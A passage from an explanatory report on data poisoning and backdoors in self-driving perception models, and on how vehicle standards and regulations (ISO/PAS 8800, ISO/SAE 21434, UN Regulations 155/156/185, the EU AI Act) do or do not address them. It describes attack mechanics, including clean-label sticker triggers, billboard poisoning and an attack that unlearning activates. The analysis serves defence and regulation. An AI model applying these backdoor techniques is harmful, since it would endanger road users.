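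Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that are unusually important to the flagged samples, did better than retraining when most of the poison was still unknown. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed the white-patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, perhaps because all of them relied on the same few weights. It also lowered overall accuracy considerably, and it failed completely when the attack had swapped labels between two classes. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The method could be a useful emergency measure for a company that has found only some of the stickers.

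Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack with two sets of correctly labelled images, one that plants a backdoor and one that suppresses it. The model behaves normally until the developer unlearns the second set at the attacker's request, which activates the backdoor. The attack worked with several unlearning methods in tests on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class set of larger photographs. A car owner with a right to have clips deleted could make such a request, so a company should test a model after unlearning as thoroughly as it would test any new release.

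Using submodels that vote makes it simpler to delete training data. If each clip has influenced only one of 50 submodels, engineers can completely remove a clip's effect by retraining that submodel from scratch without the clip.

### Which controls would have met the billboard attack

Footage of Patel and colleagues' billboards would have passed every check on the data itself. The cars filmed real screens, so the signatures would have been valid and the sensor readings consistent. A second annotator would have confirmed the colour of every lamp.

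Voting would also have failed if images were assigned individually, because some of the 3,000 poisoned images would reach every submodel. Grouping images by traffic light would confine three billboards to at most three submodels. If nine submodels would otherwise all agree, poisoning four of them would not change the result of the vote. But each submodel would learn from only about four lights, and Patel and colleagues' first classifier, trained on 24 lights in another town, scored 65.51% in this town. The defence therefore needs data from many more junctions than one town has.

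Covering the lamps before releasing a model is the most promising test, though Patel and colleagues did not try it. Classifying only a tight crop around each light might make the attack fail earlier, but it also removes useful context, such as which lane the light applies to.

If the attack had succeeded anyway, the path check would have let the car drive through a red light reported as green, and only the detection of crossing traffic might have stopped it. Cleanup would have been comparatively easy because all the poisoned clips came from a few known places. With reliable location records, engineers could have deleted every poisoned clip and retrained from scratch.

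## Safety cases, standards and regulation

Companies choose most of these controls themselves unless a customer or regulator demands evidence. Standards describe how engineers should manage data and deal with attackers, and vehicle regulations specify what a manufacturer must show before it sells a car or changes its software. Poisoning is awkward to cover under either because the attack is a security problem and the resulting error is a safety problem, which companies often assign to different teams.

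### Datasets as safety-relevant products

In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset as a product with its own requirements, design and tests, like a brake controller. Abbaspour and colleagues describe six stages in a dataset's lifecycle. The last column of the table is inferred from the attacks described earlier.

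| Stage | What engineers do | Where poisoning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Derive the data they need from the car's safety requirements and operating conditions | They may never write down that the data must be free of planted cues |
| Design | Choose sources, metadata and the split into training and test sets | An outside source may already be poisoned |
| Implementation | Collect, generate, clean and label the data | Most of the attacks take place here |
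| Verification | Check the dataset against its written requirements | The checks find only what breaks a written requirement |
| Validation | Check that the dataset serves its purpose in realistic scenarios | The trigger is probably missing from the scenarios |
| Maintenance | Watch for changes on the road and revise the dataset | Every revision lets in new clips |

Abbaspour and colleagues also list nine properties that a safe dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dirty-label attack violates correctness. A clean-label attack is harder to classify, because speed-limit signs with yellow squares are real signs with correct labels and a traceable origin. They arguably violate representativeness, since 1% of the speed-limit signs in the first section's example had a square and hardly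 any on the road do. However, an engineer would notice this only by counting yellow squares.

Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test sets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe using the same city streets in both sets as a typical violation. Using separate streets, like protecting the test set, keeps false labels out of the test but may not expose the billboard attack.

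#### Looking for hazards

Abbaspour and colleagues compare four methods of finding weaknesses in a dataset. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement, and might find that the dataset lacks pedestrians at night. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and traces its causes, while failure mode and effects analysis starts with one failure, such as a wrong label, and traces its effects. System-theoretic process analysis is used to find unsafe decisions anywhere in the process, including training.

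Engineers can use all four to look for poisoning, but only if they think of it. The guideword "wrong" does not help with the yellow squares, because no label is wrong. "As well as", another common guideword, is more useful because it prompts the team to consider what else the images show besides the sign. The team might then write a requirement that limits the number of images per place, which a program can check.

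#### Three checks that a clean-label sample passes

The framework's worked examples show how engineers turn requirements into tests:

- **Number of images.** One requirement asks for at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test set. Another asks for at least 10,000 images for training and validation. A set of 9,000 fails.
- **Complete annotation.** Every one of those 10,000 or more images must have annotations. A set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have them.
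- **Occlusion.** Other objects may hide at most 70% of a labelled pedestrian. A value of 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. A sample at exactly 70% also fails if somebody measured the occlusion incorrectly.

The 50 speed-limit signs with yellow squares would pass all three checks. They count towards the required 10,000 images, their annotations are complete and correct, and a small sticker hides far less of a sign than a similar occlusion limit would allow. None of the checks tests for a link between a sticker and a class, which the attack depends on. The examples are meant to illustrate test methods and don't include a test for poisoning.

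A fourth method, error guessing, is more promising. Engineers use their experience to think of likely mistakes and build tests for them. In the example, they create synthetic scenes with shadows that a model might take for obstacles. They could do the same with stickers. Ten colours, five shapes and ten positions give 500 combinations, and showing each on 20 stop signs takes 10,000 synthetic images, which is a practical number. These tests might well find the yellow square, but they would miss a picture of a dog on a billboard unless somebody had thought to test for that too.

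### Deliberate threats under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard from ISO and the engineering association SAE International, covers cybersecurity in vehicle development. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list what needs protection, describe how an attacker could damage it, and rate the harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. They also rate how feasible each attack is and combine the ratings into a risk value. They then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

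One method suggested in an annex rates attack feasibility by adding up points for what the attacker needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low and 25 or more very low. The table applies this method to two invented attackers who want the next model to misread stop signs.

| What the attacker needs | Annotator who falsifies labels | Stranger who puts up stickers |
|---|---|---|
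| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 |
| Skill | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14, medium | 24, low |

The stranger's rating depends almost entirely on time, most of it spent waiting for the fleet to film the signs and for the company to retrain. If the analyst counts only a week of actual work, the time score falls from 17 to 1 and the total to 8, which raises the feasibility from low to high. Neither total measures whether the stickers would work, and in the experiments with faces, a plain trigger added to correctly labelled images often had no effect. To get a realistic rating, the analyst has to test the attack on the company's own training process.

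The standard's scope is also a problem, because it covers the electronics and software in production vehicles, while the training set sits on the company's servers or with a contractor. A company may analyse those outside systems in the same way, but they remain out of scope. General information security standards do apply to them, but those standards protect files against tampering, and a camera that accurately records an attacker's sticker produces a file that nobody has tampered with.

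#### Between two teams

Safety standards leave a matching gap. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. A safety engineer could therefore leave a poisoned clip to the security team, which could accept it because it is an authentic file from a real car.

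Safety and security teams also reason differently about probability. Suppose one stop sign in a million has a yellow square and a backdoored model misreads 85% of those. The backdoor then causes less than one error per million stop signs, which a safety engineer may consider negligible. But an attacker who knows about it can put a square on the sign at one busy junction, and every car with that model then has an 85% chance of misreading that sign, even though the overall error rate barely changes. A joint analysis would combine the security team's estimate of who could reach the data with the safety team's estimate of what happens on the road.

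### A safety case for one retrained release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a main claim and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. If a company retrained its sign-reading model, for example, its main claim could be that "Release 9 reads stop signs safely enough for driverless operation in the approved cities." The company would support this by arguing that the data suit the task, the model passed its tests, and the company can handle what the tests missed.

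| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that poisoning leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The training data suit the task | Image counts, label audits, signed clips | Clean-label samples pass these checks |
| Outsiders can't easily change the data | Threat analysis, access logs, limits per car and place | Anyone can alter a public street |
| Errors are rare | No errors on 3,000 stop signs in a protected test set | The result covers only signs like those in the test |
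| Release 9 is no worse than release 8 | Both models' results on the same recordings, by place | Both may have the same backdoor |
| The car can cope with a misread sign | Map data, detection of crossing traffic | The map may be out of date, and crossing traffic may appear late |
| The company can reverse the release | Stored models, clip records, monitoring of the fleet | An accident may be the first warning |

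For the third row, if a model misreads a share q of stop signs, the chance that it reads all n signs in a test correctly is (1 − q)ⁿ. This is about 5% when q = 0.1% and n = 3,000, so a perfect score on 3,000 signs supports the claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that the test signs are a random sample of the signs the cars will meet. This assumption fails if an attacker chooses which signs get a yellow square, and testing 30,000 ordinary signs would not restore it.

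Good safety cases record such doubts beside the evidence, together with what would reduce them. For the third row, this could be a search for triggers in the finished model. The company can also make its claim more useful to a regulator by narrowing it to what the evidence supports, for example by stating that the evidence covers attackers who can alter streets but not ones with access to the training servers.

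Retraining weakens evidence from earlier releases. New training data can change a network's behaviour on unrelated scenes, a principle Abbaspour and colleagues refer to as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers add 1,000 pictures of trams, they can't rely on the old stop-sign results for the new model and have to run the tests again. They can reuse the structure of the safety argument and the records for unchanged data.

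### The UN regulations on cybersecurity and updates

WP.29, a forum in Geneva, develops UN vehicle regulations. Countries that apply them require a manufacturer to get each vehicle type approved before selling it. Under UN Regulation 155, this approval requires a cybersecurity management system, meaning the company's processes for finding, assessing and treating threats over a vehicle's life. An authority certifies these processes for up to three years, and the manufacturer reports on its monitoring at least once a year.

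An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider. They include employees who abuse their access to back-end servers, false satellite-positioning messages and "Sybil" attacks, which simulate many vehicles, as the scripted cars on Waze did. The annex does not list poisoned training data. A manufacturer's risk assessment could still cover it, because the regulation requires the assessment to be complete and to include risks from suppliers. An authority would have a stronger basis for insisting on this coverage if the annex named the threat.

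UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and defines software broadly enough to include digital data, so new network weights count as an update. The manufacturer has to protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle runs, and assess whether an update affects anything that an authority approved. These protections start too late to stop poisoning, which happens during training, before the update is signed. A backdoored model is the company's own software, so its signature is valid and the car installs it.

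### The driving-automation rules of 2026

In June 2026, WP.29 approved two nearly identical sets of rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, which has no type approval. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks these negotiations, 12 parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

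UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the text was adopted at the same session, but the regulation was not yet in force in early December. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. It would take effect the same day, probably at the end of January 2027.

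According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the GTR requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, validate the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, document a safety case, and monitor and report on vehicles after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* reports that Japan's representative told WP.29 the drafts rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

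A safety case lets an authority challenge the manufacturer's account of where the training data came from. This helps against poisoning because a backdoored model would pass a fixed test on ordinary signs. The challenge works only if the authority knows what to look for. When Germany and the UK proposed a UN working group on AI in 2025, they argued that authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*.

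#### Learning in service and reapproval

UN documents leave little room for a car to retrain its own perception model on the road. According to one of them, regulated safety systems do not learn through incremental training in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which must be verified, validated and assessed again before a controlled update under Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs). Under WP.29's 2024 guidance on AI, updates must not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). WP.29 deliberately called that document guidance and not a resolution, so it has less force than a regulation.

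Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer assesses every update. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update and keep the records. A monthly retraining round could therefore reach customers without a new approval each time.

Retraining on poisoned data could add a backdoor, a dangerous function that no test measures. If release 9 then scores as well as release 8 on every test, the manufacturer may conclude in good faith that the approved functions have not changed significantly, and nobody outside the company would examine the new model.

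Regulators have left several related questions for a second phase of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these include updates and their thresholds, the adaptation of software parameters, and "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has pointed out that such systems make it harder to reproduce an error and find its cause. They may also have no list of detected objects for an investigator to inspect. The group for the second phase first meets on 7–11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

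### A UN catalogue of AI risks

The UN working group on AI is preparing a reference document for manufacturers and authorities. In April 2026 it circulated a catalogue of 23 risks, arranged by stage of development from specification to use on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the catalogue includes data poisoning, explains how each risk could compromise safety, and points to sources of countermeasures such as ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act. The May 2026 draft lists poisoning among the risks of data management (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Manipulated inputs are a separate risk that France wanted to keep in the document.

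Treating run-time attacks and data poisoning as separate risks works less well for a fleet, because the inputs used in a run-time attack can also end up in the training data. A company that assigns the two risks to different people should make one of them responsible for tracking images of altered signs from the vehicles to the training set.

Several governments wanted more than a list of technical risks. The UK proposed six organisational risks, including poor management of changes, weak control of the AI supply chain and a lack of independence between a system's developers and its verifiers. All three are directly relevant to poisoning. Germany and Japan suggested recommending requirements for datasets and test thresholds. The American Automotive Policy Council, a carmakers' association, said the draft document should not pre-empt regulation, and two other industry associations questioned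 the need for long descriptions of the risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The draft was still unfinished in June, and WP.29 extended the group's mandate by a year. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group now plans to submit a formal document for June 2027. It will be a reference document. An authority could use it to ask a manufacturer about poisoning, but the catalogue itself does not require manufacturers to have an answer.

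### The Dutch proposal for AI management systems

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the same group that regulators should supervise how a company manages AI, instead of setting technical requirements for each model. The company would have an AI management system alongside those for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The AI management system would cover the data lifecycle, model development, testing, changes and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for reapproving model updates.

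Faster release is a good reason to support this. If a company retrains every month and reapproval takes three months, a model that fixes a dangerous error reaches the road three months late, when two newer models are already awaiting approval. A company that discovers poisoned clips would also want to release a clean model quickly.

The proposal also suits this kind of attack. Another round of tests would probably miss a backdoor, but one audit of the process could improve every later release by checking whether the company records where its clips come from, limits how many come from one place and can trace which models used them.

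The main objection is that an auditor sees the process and not the model, so the company in the safety-case example could follow every procedure correctly and still release a backdoored model. The proposal would also remove an outside examination when a new model replaces one that an authority has assessed. That examination may be poor at detecting backdoors, but it could catch other effects of retraining, including general damage from poisoned data.

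Processes can also deteriorate between audits, which the UK included among its proposed risks. For example, a reviewer might check 300 labels a month when an audit is due and 50 afterwards. The 2024 guidance is another obstacle because it calls for certification to be resumed when an update significantly modifies a certified function. The Netherlands would have to show that its system complies with this limit or persuade other governments to change it.

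Carmakers might welcome fewer approvals but resist another management system. In September, industry associations objected to a different proposal from the Dutch one, about which authority issues certificates. They said it would lead to double or triple approvals of the existing systems.

The case for process audits is stronger than the case for ending reapproval altogether. As a compromise, the authority could let routine updates through under an audited system but examine a random sample of them in depth, along with every update that changes the network's design, data sources or labelling model. For a sampled update, it could demand the clip records and run its own trigger search. If it sampled one in six monthly releases, it would examine about two a year, and the company would not know in advance which ones.

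### The EU AI Act and vehicles

Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. This covers a poisoned fleet clip and a downloaded model with a backdoor. An AI safety component in a car might seem to be clearly a high-risk system.

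Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Under Article 2, most of the Act does not apply to AI systems in products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's main vehicle regulations. The Act instead amended those laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

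This spares manufacturers two overlapping approval procedures, but they have a specific duty to counter poisoning only where vehicle rules create one. Otherwise, the EU relies on the general cybersecurity duties in UN Regulation 155, which it has made compulsory for new cars. The phrase "taking into account" lets the Commission decide how much of the clause to adopt. The relevant rules for driverless vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March.

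### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Nobody has to approve a retrained model before its release. The United States voted for GTR 26, so it must consider the rules under its own procedures but does not have to adopt them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the GTR relies on a safety case and sets no single performance threshold. That approach could fit self-certification, provided someone outside the company reads the safety case.

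For now, NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance, and it opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. The 15 possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases, safety management, data governance and improvements after deployment. None of the titles mentions cybersecurity or training data, although the chapter on data governance could cover poisoning. Crashes caused by a backdoor could lead to a recall, but it would come too late to prevent them.

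China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to vehicles that drive themselves, whether or not they need a human ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later. The GlobalAutoRegs summary concentrates on how a car must bring itself to a safe stop and does not mention training data. China's representative told the UN that the national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. Separate Chinese standards on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, in force for new types since January 2026, are largely similar in scope to UN Regulations 155 and 156.
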